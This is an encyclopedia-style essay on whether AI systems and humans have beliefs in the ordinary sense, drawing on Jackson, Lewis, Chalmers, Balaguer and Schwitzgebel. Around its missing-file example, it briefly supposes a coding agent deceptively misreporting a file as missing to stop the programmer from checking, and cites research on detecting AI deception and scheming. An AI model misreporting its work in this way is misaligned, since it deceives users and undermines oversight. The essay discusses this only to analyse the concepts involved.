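# Whether AI systems have beliefs in the ordinary sense, and whether belief itself survives cognitive science

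## The question and the terms it uses

Belief is the attitude people take toward whatever they regard as true. In *Belief*, an entry in an encyclopedia of cognitive science, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) give examples as different as the beliefs that 2 + 2 = 4, that God exists and that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey. People now also say that a chatbot believes a shop is closed, or believes the user is a child, and philosophers disagree about whether such remarks are ever literally true. An older dispute is about whether humans have beliefs. Eliminativists hold that nobody does, because the everyday theory that posits beliefs is false. Both disputes are about belief in the ordinary sense, which is whatever everyday speakers pick out when they say that someone believes something.

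### A human case

Heddy boards up her windows, makes some phone calls and stocks up on food. Her neighbours easily explain this by saying that she believes a hurricane is coming. This example, slightly adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), can introduce most of the vocabulary.

Heddy's belief is about a hurricane. Philosophers call any mental state that is about something an intentional state. In this sense, "intentional" has no special connection with doing things on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that an intention is one kind of intentional state, but so are beliefs, hopes, fears and desires. The thing a state is about doesn't have to exist. If the storm never forms, Heddy still had a belief about a hurricane.

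Heddy believes that a hurricane is coming. The "that" clause gives the content of her belief, which is what the belief represents as being the case, and so what would make it true or false. An intentional state that we report with such a clause is a propositional attitude. Different attitudes can share the same content. Heddy's son fears that a hurricane is coming, and a surfer hopes that one is. If no hurricane comes, Heddy will have made a mistake, but the surfer will only be disappointed.

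Philosophers use "belief" a little more broadly than most people do. In conversation, "I believe so" often signals doubt, or an opinion reached after some thought. Philosophers imply neither when they use the word, and they apply it even to things too dull to mention, such as that one has a head. A person can also believe something without thinking about it. Heddy still believes that a hurricane is coming while she counts tins of soup, and while she sleeps.

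The neighbours' explanation belongs to folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs and desires. Many philosophers treat this practice as a theory that has its own generalisations and in which beliefs are unobserved causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives a typical generalisation: someone who wants X, and believes that doing Y is the best way to get X, will tend to do Y unless something interferes. Heddy wants the house to survive, believes that boards on the windows are the best protection, and so fetches the boards. An owner with the same beliefs who hoped to collect on the insurance might leave the windows bare. Because behaviour depends on desires as well as beliefs, no single action shows what someone believes.

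Everyday practice thus assigns to belief a pattern of typical causes and effects, its folk role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four of the causal relations that philosophers have most often taken to be characteristic:

- Perception produces beliefs. Heddy sees the sea rising and comes to believe that it is rising.
- Beliefs produce further beliefs by inference. Heddy believes that ferries stop running in a hurricane, and concludes that tomorrow's ferry will not run.
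- Beliefs join with desires to produce intentions, as with the boards.
- Beliefs lead to sincere assertion. Ask Heddy why the windows are covered and she will say that a hurricane is coming.

### How a language model works

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the program as an artificial neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections that each carry a number called a weight. Text enters the network as lists of numbers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on its connections, adds them up, applies a simple function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. These results are the model's internal activity, which changes with each text while the weights stay the same.

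The text itself comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At the far end of the network comes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", the token "be" should get a very high probability. The program picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and runs the longer text through the network again, repeating this step to write a whole page. Almost all current models use a mechanism called attention, which uses information from other tokens to update the numbers that represent a token. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the model connect "it" with the class rather than the student.

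Training sets the network's weights, which begin as random numbers. During pretraining, an algorithm runs the network over websites, books, articles and computer code, often trillions of words, and gradually adjusts the weights so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. The result, called a base model, is good at continuing any text but not much use for anything else. It may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers then train it further, in a stage called posttraining, first on sample conversations and then on responses that people have ranked, to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Many recent models also learn at this stage to write out their reasoning before they answer. The finished model's outputs express a fairly steady character, such as a helpful assistant.

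A model on its own has no memory of earlier exchanges. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, treat it as a mathematical function *f* that turns a prompt *p* into an answer *a*:

f(p) → a

Nothing inside the model changes between one call and the next. A chatbot seems to remember what the user said ten minutes ago because the surrounding software feeds the conversation back in with each new message. An answer can therefore draw on information stored in the weights during training and on information in the context window, which is the text the model is given. The textbook compares the weights to long-term knowledge and the context window to working memory. One set of weights can serve thousands of conversations at once. An instance is the weights together with one particular conversation or task.

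Models now do much more than converse. An agent, as the textbook defines it, is a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary code wrapped around the model. The harness assembles the prompt, reads the output, and carries out any command it finds there, such as searching the web, running a program or changing a file. It then adds the result to the context window and calls the model again. This loop can run for hours without human involvement.

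### The missing file

Suppose a programmer asks such an agent to start a company's booking service. The agent runs the start command, which fails with an error message. The agent reports that the configuration file, which holds the service's settings, is missing. It searches the project's folders for the file, doesn't find it, writes a new one with standard settings, and starts the service again.

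The model generated the tokens of a search command. The harness ran the command on the computer and added the result, an empty list, to the end of the transcript. The model then received the longer transcript and generated the text of a new file, which the harness saved to disk.

Does the agent believe that the file is missing? If a human colleague had done the same things in the same order, we would readily say that the colleague wanted the service to run, believed that the file was missing, and acted accordingly. The episode fits the folk generalisation as well as Heddy's boards do. A sceptic will reply that the model learned from countless records of programmers at work, that such records usually continue with a search and then a new file, and that this is enough to explain what the agent did. Van Duijn and colleagues respond that an agent which deletes a file and then cannot open it gets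 feedback from the world on its use of the words "file" and "delete". But they add that this feedback arrives mostly as more text, and that it changes the weights only if developers later train on the record. They know of no test of whether acting in this way changes what a model represents.

The answer matters for deciding whether an AI system has lied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that someone else will believe it. If the file had been in its folder all along, the agent's report would have been false, but it could have been a lie only if the agent believed that the file was there. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers also define deception and scheming by AI systems in terms of the system's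 beliefs and intentions, so anyone who tests a model for dishonesty needs some account of what the model believes.

### Two questions

Anyone who says yes or no about the missing file has taken a position on both what must be true of a state for it to be a belief and whether that is true of this system. No experiment on a language model will answer the first question, because it is about a concept. The second is about how a particular system behaves and what goes on inside it, which we can't learn by reflecting on the word "belief".

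Research on language models shows how easily the conceptual question of what counts as a belief can be separated from the factual question of how models behave. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* offers a way to check whether a model's outputs fit together as if they came from a single underlying state of belief, and finds that talk of beliefs can be a useful way to describe models. It leaves open what would justify the word "belief", and concedes that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts an answer to the conceptual question, that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. It then has difficulty applying this answer, because what a model appears to believe shifts with the context far more than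 a person's or an animal's beliefs do.

What counts as evidence also depends on how the conceptual question is answered. Someone who thinks a belief is an inner representation will want to look for one inside the network, while someone who thinks predictable behaviour is enough will watch what the agent does with the file. Millière and Buckner argue that background assumptions like these, often unstated, explain how well-informed people can examine the same system and reach opposite verdicts. As the philosopher Frank Jackson observed, winning the argument by stipulating a definition settles nothing about the ordinary concept.

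Both questions apply equally to Heddy. Eliminativism is the view that, for human beings, the answer to the second question is no. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, eliminativists reason in two steps. First, beliefs as we ordinarily conceive of them have certain properties, above all their content and their typical causes and effects. Second, nothing in the human head has those properties, or comes close enough. They conclude that there are no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no demons causing the behaviour that people once blamed on them. Whether the second step is right depends on psychology and neuroscience.

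It makes sense to consider human beings and AI systems together because any requirement for belief applies to both. If a belief has to be a separate inner item that someone can gain or lose by itself, the agent may well have no beliefs, but neither does Heddy if human brains turn out to contain no such items. If the right pattern of behaviour is enough, Heddy has beliefs whatever neuroscientists discover, but it becomes much harder to deny that the agent has them too. People who are sure that human beings have beliefs, and equally sure that machines do not, have to explain which requirement human beings meet and machines fail.

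Jessica's half-serious blog post *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* illustrates the difficulty. A speaker who studies medical decisions by language models mentions the models' "beliefs", and the audience objects that it isn't clear models have beliefs as people do. The speaker answers that human beliefs aren't so clear either, because what people report depends on how researchers ask and often fails to explain their later decisions. This doesn't persuade the audience, so the speaker tries "subjective distributions", then "belief-like representation", and finally "pseudo-probability vectors". By the end, the audience has let the speaker explain almost none of the research. One reader commented that chatbots don't have beliefs, but that arguably humans don't either.

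Some of the objections in that seminar are about consciousness, meaning whether a system has any experience or feeling. When the speaker tries "risk representations", someone protests that models don't feel things. Perhaps they don't. Millière and Buckner report an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious, but on belief they find positions ranging from flat denial to the view that models literally have beliefs. The two questions can have different answers because most of what a person believes is not present to consciousness at any given moment, as when Heddy is asleep. A few philosophers tie the two together. On one view described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to believe something is to feel conviction about it or to be disposed to feel it, so a system that could feel nothing would believe nothing.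 That view makes a claim about what belief requires, and the claim needs an argument.

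## Why defining belief for oneself does not settle the question

Anyone who doesn't want to argue about what belief requires can define the word for themselves. People may use a word however they like, and if their definition is easy to check, they will soon have an answer about the missing file. Frank Jackson's *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998) explains why such an answer has little value.

The book defends conceptual analysis, which means working out what counts as an instance of a concept. *Jackson's Armchair* (Kingsbury and McKeown-Green, 2008) explains that the method is to imagine possible cases and sort them into those the concept applies to, those it doesn't, and those we are unsure about. People do something like this all the time without calling it philosophy. If a friend says you must be doing well because your house is worth $700,000, you might answer that this only means you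 could sell it for about that much, and you don't want to sell.

### Finding a place for beliefs

Jackson begins with what he calls the location problem. Physicalists hold that everything is physical, but a complete description of the world in their terms would mention particles and forces and never use the word "belief." They therefore have to explain how Heddy's belief that a hurricane is coming fits into that description. They can show that the description already includes the belief in other terms, or they can say that it doesn't exist.

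*A Defense of Conceptual Analysis* (2007), a handout for a philosophy course, reconstructs what it would take to find a place for the belief. Let Φ be a statement of all the physical facts, which adds that the world contains nothing beyond what those facts require. Let Ψ be the statement that Heddy believes that a hurricane is coming, and suppose that Ψ is true. If physicalism is true, any possible world that matches ours physically, with nothing extra, matches ours in every other respect as well. So Ψ is true in every possible world where Φ is true:

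□(Φ → Ψ)

The box means "in every possible world". Put less formally, the physical facts determine what Heddy believes. If they don't, either she has no such belief or physicalism is false.

Jackson also thinks that if physicalism is true, someone who knew all the physical facts and understood the word "belief" could in principle work out what everybody believes by reasoning alone. Many philosophers reject this, and Balog (2001), in *Commentary on Frank Jackson's From Metaphysics to Ethics*, finds it astonishing. She points out that, if Jackson is right, anyone who doubts that facts about thought follow from physics in this way must deny that there are thoughts, revise the concept, accept facts that are not physical, or hold that talk about thoughts doesn't state facts. Laurence and Margolis (2003), in *Concepts and Conceptual Analysis*, reply that one could also add to the list of basic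 ingredients, since nothing guarantees that the world is as orderly as some philosophers would like. They also doubt that anyone could know by reflection that water is H₂O.

The case against private definitions does not depend on the ambitious claim. Chemists discovered the composition of water by experiment rather than by thinking about the word, but they still needed some idea of which substance to test. Similarly, a philosopher who counts beliefs among the basic ingredients of the world still has to say what beliefs are.

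### The handbill

The handout sets out the rest of Jackson's argument as three premises. Applied to belief, they are:

1. Anyone who accepts that there are beliefs, and doesn't want to rely on faith, must explain how the physical facts make it true that people have them.
2. To explain this, they must define the subject, which means saying what would count as a belief.
3. To define the subject, they must analyse the ordinary concept of belief.

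Eliminativists have to define the subject too. Someone who reports that the brain contains no beliefs must know what they failed to find.

Physics offers a successful example of this kind of explanation. In the theory of heat, the temperature of a gas played a certain role. When scientists learned that a gas consists of independently moving molecules, they could see that the average kinetic energy of the molecules played that role. According to Kingsbury and McKeown-Green, scientists could see this only because they already knew what role temperature was supposed to play. Similarly, a neuroscientist who wants to identify a pattern of activity as Heddy's belief needs to know what role a belief is supposed to play.

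Jackson compares the definition of a subject to a wanted poster. A bounty hunter is looking for the person, not the poster, but won't get far without reading it. Critics reply that the poster may get the person's face wrong, a point made in the handout, and that even with a perfect poster, the bounty hunter still has to find the person and work out how to capture them. Kingsbury and McKeown-Green accept that a search can improve the description, but deny that it can do without one. They imagine discovering that a mortal but all-knowing mouse created the world. Even if we learned everything about the mouse, we would still have to ask what we had meant by "God" to decide whether God had created the world.

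None of this yet explains why we have to use the ordinary description rather than a new one. Jackson gives a reason in a passage on moral words, quoted in *Jackson's Empirical Assumptions* (Stich and Weinberg 2001). He agrees with Lewis Carroll's Humpty Dumpty that we may mean what we like by our words, but says that if we want to address other people's concerns, "we had better mean what they mean". Otherwise we have no claim to be discussing, in another of his phrases, "the subject we folk suppose is up for discussion". Stich and Weinberg doubt that philosophers know what other people mean as well as Jackson supposes, but this is an objection to how he finds the ordinary concept, and it doesn't support replacing that concept with a private one.

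### Easy victories

Jackson's examples of private definitions concern free action and belief. Suppose a philosopher defines a free action, whatever others mean by the term, as one that the agent would not have done had he or she chosen otherwise. Under this definition, free actions certainly exist. They are also compatible with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, because determinism allows that a different choice would have led to a different action. But people who worry about whether they are free will not feel that this two-line proof answers their question.

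Someone could define a belief as any information-carrying state that causes people to utter sentences such as "I believe that snow is white". People do utter such sentences, and presumably some information-carrying state causes them to do it, so on this definition beliefs exist and eliminativists are wrong. Jackson objects that this turns an interesting debate into an easy deduction from a stipulation and facts that everyone already accepted. The original question was whether states that fit our ordinary conception of belief, or something suitably close to it, will survive what cognitive science discovers about the brain.

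The minimal definition leaves out almost everything that Heddy's neighbours rely on. It requires a state to carry some information and cause an utterance, but the state need not carry the information that a hurricane is coming or lead anyone to fetch boards. An eliminativist could agree that Heddy has a "belief" of this sort and still deny that any belief explains why she covered the windows.

The definition also makes the software agent a believer, as long as a machine may count as a speaker. While the agent works, the model's internal activity carries information about the error message and the empty search result. When asked what is wrong, the agent will readily say, "I believe that the configuration file is missing." But a thermostat with a loudspeaker would also meet the definition if it played a recording of "I believe that it is cold" whenever the temperature fell below fifteen degrees,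 while Heddy's dog would not, because it has never uttered a sentence.

A sceptic can win the argument just as easily by saying that belief requires a living brain. The agent has none, so it believes nothing, whatever it did about the file. Perhaps belief really does require a living brain. Someone might argue that only a living thing has anything at stake in being right, or that only brains can produce states with content, and others could examine those reasons. But a sceptic who offers the requirement purely as a definition has only explained how they use the word "belief".

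Two people may agree on every fact about the agent, including the commands, the transcript and the activity in the network, and still disagree about whether to call it a believer. Each could have reached their verdict before the agent ran.

Jackson accepts that the ordinary concept can be improved. He writes that there is "nothing sacrosanct about folk theory", and the words "suitably close" leave room for change, though how much is disputed. The philosopher William Lycan, whom Kingsbury and McKeown-Green discuss, is willing to give up large parts of the commonsense theory of belief and still say that he is talking about belief. Kingsbury and McKeown-Green reply that if what we find is very unlike what we were looking for, either we have changed the subject or our concept has changed along the way. But they allow that Lycan may be right for a reason he doesn't give. Perhaps ordinary speakers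 care more that beliefs are a real kind of thing in nature than that most of what they say about beliefs is true. If so, the ordinary concept itself allows a great deal of correction.

The handout argues, more strictly, that a philosopher who replaces the ordinary notion of free action with a nearby one that does the same job has introduced a new expression that sounds like the old one, not corrected anyone's theory of free action. *Red, Bitter, Best*, Yablo's review of Jackson's book, also describes such tweaking as a change in what we mean by the word. The disagreement is partly about how to count meanings, and nobody has a formula for that. In practice, someone who revises the concept of belief can say which parts they have dropped and why the rest still deserves the name, while someone who defines belief as whatever makes people say "I believe" has explained neither.

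### When a private definition is legitimate

Scientists and philosophers often need to stipulate meanings. Suppose a researcher writes, "I will call an internal state of the agent a tracking state if it varies with which files are on the disk and affects the agent's next command." Nobody should object that ordinary people don't talk like this, because the researcher has labelled the term as new. The researcher can now find out whether the agent has any tracking states. If it has one for the configuration file, changing that state would, at least sometimes, change what the agent does next. It doesn't follow that the agent was sincere when it reported the file missing, because sincerity is not part of the definition.

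A problem arises if the researcher calls the same thing a belief. In the methods section, "belief" means a tracking state. In the conclusion, the researcher may warn that the agent knowingly misled its user, which requires "belief" in the ordinary sense. A reader can catch the switch by substituting the definition wherever the word appears. "The agent reported that the file was missing while it had a tracking state for the file" may be true and worth knowing, but it no longer suggests that the agent knowingly misled anyone.

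Another sign is how someone responds to awkward cases. Suppose the person with the undemanding definition learns that it counts a talking thermostat as a believer and excludes every dog. If they see this as a problem, they were trying to describe the ordinary concept and should revise their account. If they reply that this is simply how they use the word, that is a good defence of a stipulation, but they can't then claim to have refuted eliminativism.

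Scientists can also define belief for themselves without noticing. Kingsbury and McKeown-Green describe a researcher who wants to explain how animals, including humans, keep track of their surroundings and plan ahead. The researcher might use everyday ascriptions of belief as data, much as linguists use speakers' judgements about which sentences are grammatical. The resulting theory could be excellent, but they advise against presenting it as a theory of what belief is until someone has also studied what ordinary speakers are committed to when they talk about belief. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, whom they quote, adds that the researcher would need to know how much everyday words for mental states depend on the everyday picture of the mind being accurate. If they depend on it heavily and the picture is wrong, the words may refer to nothing, however good the new theory is.

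### Why the word might not matter

Many people will find all this attention to a word exasperating, as Luke Muehlhauser does in his blog post *Conceptual Analysis and Moral Theory* (2011). He starts with Albert and Barry, who are arguing about whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. Albert uses "sound" to mean vibrations in the air, while Barry uses it to mean an experience in someone's head. They agree that the air vibrated and that nobody heard anything, but they could still argue for hours. Albert might point out that a computer stores a "sound file" without anyone listening, and Barry might imagine aliens who have no ears but hear sounds in their heads.

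Muehlhauser thinks that much philosophy looks like this. His example is Timothy Schroeder's book on desire, which raises eight objections to the theory that to desire something is to be disposed to act to get it. By Muehlhauser's count, seven of them rest on intuitions about what the word "desire" means. One is based on imagined creatures that want the weather to be a certain way but have no disposition to do anything about it. Muehlhauser would rather "taboo" the word, or forbid its use, so that speakers have to say what they mean in other terms. He criticises Jackson for trying to find the meaning of moral words in commonplaces that most people accept. He argues that individuals and groups are themselves confused about what these words mean, so a debate about which commonplaces count will never end.

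Avoiding the word "belief" works well in the case of the missing file. Researchers could still find out whether anything inside the model varies with whether the file exists, whether the agent would search again if it learned that someone had renamed the folder, and whether it would give the same report if the programmer asked in a different way.

Balaguer's *The Metaphysical Irrelevance of the Compatibilism Debate* uses an example to argue for this impatience. Astronomers have found an object called Wilma that orbits the sun beyond Pluto, and they know its size, composition and path. Two linguists, Carstairs and Caruthers, have rival theories of what "planet" means, and Wilma is a planet on only one of them. Whether the solar system has another planet therefore depends on which linguist is right, yet it would be bizarre to say that the linguists are doing astronomy. Balaguer then changes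 the story so that nobody knows whether Wilma exists. Caruthers announces that there is no further planet, whatever the astronomers find, because Wilma wouldn't count as one. He may be right, but he has told the astronomers nothing about the solar system.

Balaguer says the same about free will. Philosophers have described several kinds of freedom, such as the ability to act as one chooses and the ability to make choices that nothing earlier determined. We can label each kind and find out which ones human beings have. Deciding which kind deserves the name "free will" would then teach us nothing more about how people make decisions. Balaguer considers the reply that we need to know what free will is before we can look for it, which is more or less the point of the handbill. He thinks the reply is right but trivial, because an investigator can always define new terms and go straight to the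 facts. Philosophers help when they devise a new analysis of freedom, because it suggests something new to look for, but not when they argue over which analysis is correct.

Chalmers's *Conceptual Analysis and Ordinary Language Philosophy* gives the most developed version of this view. He recommends listing the roles we want belief to play and finding out which states play them, instead of asking what belief is. Different states, B1, B2 and B3, may play different roles, and once we know which roles each plays, it matters little which state is "really" belief. In the missing file example, B1 might be an internal state that guides the search command, B2 a stable pattern in what the agent says and does, and B3 a standing readiness to defend the report and take it back if it proves wrong. An agent could have B1 without B3. Chalmers expects this kind of result for most philosophical terms, because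 different speakers connect a word with different roles and no single thing plays all of them best.

He also explains why an argument from the meaning of a word often fails to persuade an opponent. Suppose a philosopher proves that "free will" means the ability to do what one wants, and concludes that people have free will even if determinism is true. An opponent who thinks that determinism would excuse everyone from blame can accept the proof and reply that free will in this sense isn't enough for moral responsibility. They still disagree about blame. To get any further, the philosopher needs the opponent to accept what Chalmers calls a role premise, here the claim that free will is enough for moral responsibility.

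One of Jackson's own disputes may have been partly of this kind. In an exchange with Jackson and Mason, Stich recalls being surprised to hear that Jackson did not think of folk psychology as something in the head. Stich had always assumed they both meant a theory in people's heads, and he wonders whether some of their disagreements about folk psychology were ever real.

### What people conclude from the word

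Chalmers and Balaguer are right if we only want to know what the agent is like. Given a full account of its internal states and behaviour, deciding whether it has "beliefs" would tell us nothing more about it. But people usually also want to know whether the agent lied and whether to trust its next report, and they ordinarily settle such questions about one another partly by asking what the other person believed.

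Suppose the file was in its folder all along, and researchers find a B1 state in the model indicating that it was, yet the agent reported the file missing. A liar must believe that the statement is false, so accusing the agent of lying requires the premise that B1 does in the agent what belief does in a liar. This is a role premise in Chalmers's sense. If B1 had no influence on the report, the agent would resemble a colleague who once wrote the file's location in a notebook and never looked at it again, and we would say that this colleague had made a mistake. If B1 did shape the report, and the agent worded it to keep the programmer from looking in the folder, the accusation would be much stronger. Calling B1 a belief at the outset doesn't tell us which of these happened.

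Trust similarly depends on what we expect a believer to do. When a colleague believes that a file is missing, we expect her to say the same to the next person who asks, to plan around it, and to change her mind if she sees the file. Someone who says that the programmer can rely on the agent's report because the agent believes it has to show that the agent's state is stable enough to support those expectations, since a model's apparent beliefs shift easily with the context.

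Balaguer could resist this argument with the method he uses for moral responsibility. He proposes that we define a separate kind of responsibility for each kind of freedom, and then note which kinds people have. By the same method, we could say that the agent lied in a sense that requires B1 but not in a sense that requires B3. If someone asks which kind of responsibility it would be fair to hold people to, Balaguer answers that each kind presumably has its own kind of fairness, and that asking which is really fair is asking about the ordinary notion of fairness.

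This is consistent, but it won't help a programmer decide whether to keep using the agent. She needs to know which of the two kinds of lying is a reason to stop, and she can't learn that from more labels. Balaguer doesn't claim that she can. His conclusion is about the nature of human decision-making, and he allows that the meaning of "free will" may be worth caring about for other reasons. He and Jackson disagree less than they seem to, since a complete description of the agent can still leave someone's question about it unanswered.

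Chalmers would have us list the roles we want belief to play, but most of that list comes from everyday practice, so we still rely on the ordinary concept. Kingsbury and McKeown-Green point out that people reveal their concepts in much more than their choice of words. For example, they show what they count as a person by whom they punish and whom they marry. Similarly, people show what they count as belief when they excuse one false statement as a mistake and resent another as a lie. An investigator who avoids the word "belief" but wants to discuss lying will still have to study this practice.

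Chalmers allows that we can also ask what a word ought to mean. He suggests that the argument over whether Pluto is a planet was about this, since the astronomers already agreed on the facts about Pluto. Because people have limited time and attention, the choice of a word affects which questions they raise and which conclusions they jump to. Someone could argue on these grounds that we should extend "belief" to language models because the word makes their behaviour easier to predict, or that we should withhold it because users who hear it will trust a chatbot too much. Both arguments concern how we should use the word from now on, and neither shows that the agent believed, in the sense its programmer had in mind, that the file was missing.

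## What the ordinary concept of belief requires

The programmer probably couldn't define the sense of "believed" she had in mind, but she can tell a colleague who believes that a file is missing from one who is only pretending to, and she knows what to expect of each. Philosophers who want to spell out the ordinary concept start from this ability. They collect remarks about belief that nearly everyone accepts, test them on real and imaginary cases, and work out what a state would have to do for the remarks to be true of it.

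### Belief as whatever fills a role

The philosopher David Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explains the method with a detective story. A detective tells the people gathered in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to kill Mr. Body. According to the detective, X and Body were once partners in Uganda. On Tuesday night Y set a bomb in the attic, X handed Z a lead pipe, and X then fired through the French windows. The listeners have never heard these names before, and the detective never explains them, but by the end everybody understands them. X is whoever did what X does in the story. If Plum fits everything the detective said about X, Peacock fits Y, Mustard fits Z, and no other three people fit, then X is Plum. This follows from the story and the facts about Plum, so the listeners aren't adopting it as a convenient hypothesis.

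Lewis suggests treating "belief", "desire" and "pain" as names of the same sort. The story behind them is everyday psychology, a collection of platitudes about what causes mental states, how they affect each other and what people do as a result. A platitude counts only if it is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does.

A small example shows how the definition works. Stich and Ravenscroft (1993), in *What is Folk Psychology?*, offer three truisms that will serve, once we add a belief to the last of them:

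1. Someone who watches a traffic light turn from red to green usually comes to believe that it has changed.
2. Someone who believes that all scorpions are poisonous, and then comes to believe that Henry's pet is a scorpion, will typically conclude, and so believe, that Henry's pet is poisonous.
3. Someone at a bar who desires a beer, and believes that ordering one is the way to get it, will typically order one unless a stronger desire interferes.

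Join these into one long sentence and call it T. Since it is about belief and desire, we can write it as

T[belief, desire]

Lewis treats belief as a single relation between a person and a claim, so one name will do however many things people believe. Now cross out "belief" and "desire" wherever they occur and put the variables x and y in their place. The truism about the bar becomes: "Someone at a bar who has y towards getting a beer, and has x towards the claim that ordering one is the way to get it, will typically order one unless a stronger y interferes." Do the same with the other two, and add that there are such states:

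∃x ∃y T[x, y]

The symbol ∃ means "there is". Logicians call this a Ramsey sentence, after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. It no longer contains the words "belief" and "desire", but it still says that there are two states which stand in the right causal relations to traffic lights, beer and each other. The definition follows:

⟨belief, desire⟩ = the one pair ⟨x, y⟩ such that T[x, y]

Belief is whatever plays the x role when something else, desire, plays the y role. We have to define belief and desire together because the truism about the bar involves both. The definition isn't circular, since neither word appears on its right-hand side.

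The definition also leaves open what the states are made of. Suppose that neuroscientists find a kind of brain activity, N, that does what x does. Lewis's argument then runs:

Belief = the state that fills role R (from the meaning of "belief")
N = the state that fills role R (from neuroscience)
Therefore, belief = N

He adds that different states might fill the role in different species, or even in different people. This is commonsense functionalism, the view that to have a belief is to have a state that fills the role common sense gives that belief. The definition doesn't restrict what the state is made of, so it doesn't exclude silicon.

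Three truisms are far too few. An engineer could more or less satisfy them with a toy that registers green lights, prints "poisonous" when someone types "scorpion", and presses a button for beer whenever a switch is on. An adequate list would also cover surprise, forgetting, lying, wishful thinking and changing one's mind, and each addition would make it harder for a simple device to qualify.

Every addition also raises the risk that one of the truisms is false. Lewis therefore requires only that most of them hold. With three truisms, "most" means at least two:

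(1 and 2) or (1 and 3) or (2 and 3)

Small errors don't matter much either. If the detective said that Y went up to the attic at 11:17, and the right time was 11:37, we wouldn't conclude that Y doesn't exist. Each name refers to whatever comes nearest to fitting the story, as long as it comes near enough and nothing else comes equally near. Lewis admits that this nearness is hard to analyse, and he offers no way to measure it. Much of the dispute over eliminativism is about how near something must come to count.

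Lewis hypothesizes that the words of everyday psychology mean what they would have meant if somebody had invented it the way the detective invented his story, though he acknowledges that nobody did. He hasn't tested this, but he mentions one piece of evidence, that the platitudes seem close to true by definition. If a man told us that beliefs never affect what people say or do, we would suspect that he didn't understand the word "belief".

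### Liars, actors and a Martian

Jackson and Pettit (1990), in *In defence of folk psychology*, also define belief by its folk role, but they think we know the role mostly implicitly. Just as a racing driver may take a corner well without being able to say how, people can usually tell who believes what without being able to list the signs they rely on.

Stich and Ravenscroft give two reasons to expect most of this knowledge to be implicit. First, people will agree to endlessly many truisms like the one about Henry's pet, too many for anyone to have stored one by one. Second, the truisms people can state are probably too few to explain how well they predict each other. They must be using more general principles, much as speakers follow rules of grammar that they would need a course in linguistics to understand. Stich and Ravenscroft also point out that a philosopher can organise the truisms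 without claiming to describe anything in people's heads, but several quite different theories may then organise them equally well, so there may be no single correct way to write the role down.

Cases can still rule out bad definitions of belief, such as the definition on which believing that snow is white means being disposed to say "snow is white". A liar may be disposed to say this while believing that snow is black, and an actor says it because it is in the script. What people say is evidence of what they believe only when the words come from the right source.

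Jackson and Pettit argue that doing everything a believer would do, in private as well as in public, is still not quite enough for belief. That requirement would exclude the actor, who stops when the play is over, but it would not exclude a body steered by a Martian. Suppose the Martian makes a human body board up its windows, buy soup and tell the neighbours about a hurricane, exactly as Heddy does. The body has no beliefs about hurricanes. If anyone has beliefs here, it is the Martian, who may know that the weather will be fine.

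Jackson and Pettit deny that the core of the ordinary concept requires a belief to be one inner state that produces everything the believer says and does. Suppose that one mechanism in Heddy's brain led her to warn the neighbours and a different one led her to fetch the boards. If both responded to the same forecast, and both would have stopped if the forecast had changed, it is hard to imagine the neighbours deciding that she never believed a hurricane was coming. They had no opinion about how many mechanisms produced her actions. Some eliminativists argue that nothing in the brain is as unified as a belief would have to be, but this argument works only if people who attribute beliefs do have such an opinion.

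The role is still demanding enough to exclude most things. Jackson and Pettit give the example of the Taj Mahal, which has no beliefs or desires because it doesn't satisfy the theory. They also think we have unusually strong evidence that human beings satisfy the theory, because it is only about what states do.

### Interpretation, disposition or representation

Philosophers who agree about much of the role still disagree about what we are describing when we say that Heddy believes something.

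Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson start with an observer who is trying to make sense of what someone does. The observer assumes that the person is largely rational, considers what beliefs and desires would make her behaviour reasonable in her situation, and uses them to predict what she will do next. If an interpretation works well enough, she has the beliefs it ascribes to her. Her brain matters only because it affects her behaviour. Schwitzgebel illustrates this with an impossible example in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. If something made of solid balsa wood always acted and reacted exactly like a person who thinks that plaid dungarees are hideous, it would think so too.

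Schwitzgebel is a dispositionalist. On his view, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so when asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revulsion at the sight of them, to think less of a friend's taste for wearing them, and so on indefinitely. These dispositions involve feelings and thoughts as well as behaviour, and they hold only if nothing interferes. A kind person might keep quiet about a purchase a friend is proud of, and someone who wanted to repel a suitor might even wear the dungarees, which would fit the belief. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain explains why she acts as she does, but being an extravert consists in having a certain pattern of dispositions, so anyone with the same pattern would be just as extraverted.

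He supports this with two cases. An alien whose insides are as different from ours as possible sees an advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils, and from then on thinks badly of anyone who wears them. Most of us would say that it finds them hideous. A creature with insides just like ours that had none of these reactions, and no special reason to suppress them, would not find them hideous. He also considers what we want the word "belief" for. If we reserved it for creatures built like us and said that the aliens have "schmeliefs", we would soon need a third word for what beliefs and schmeliefs have in common. We would use that word more than the other two, because we rarely know how a new acquaintance is built inside.

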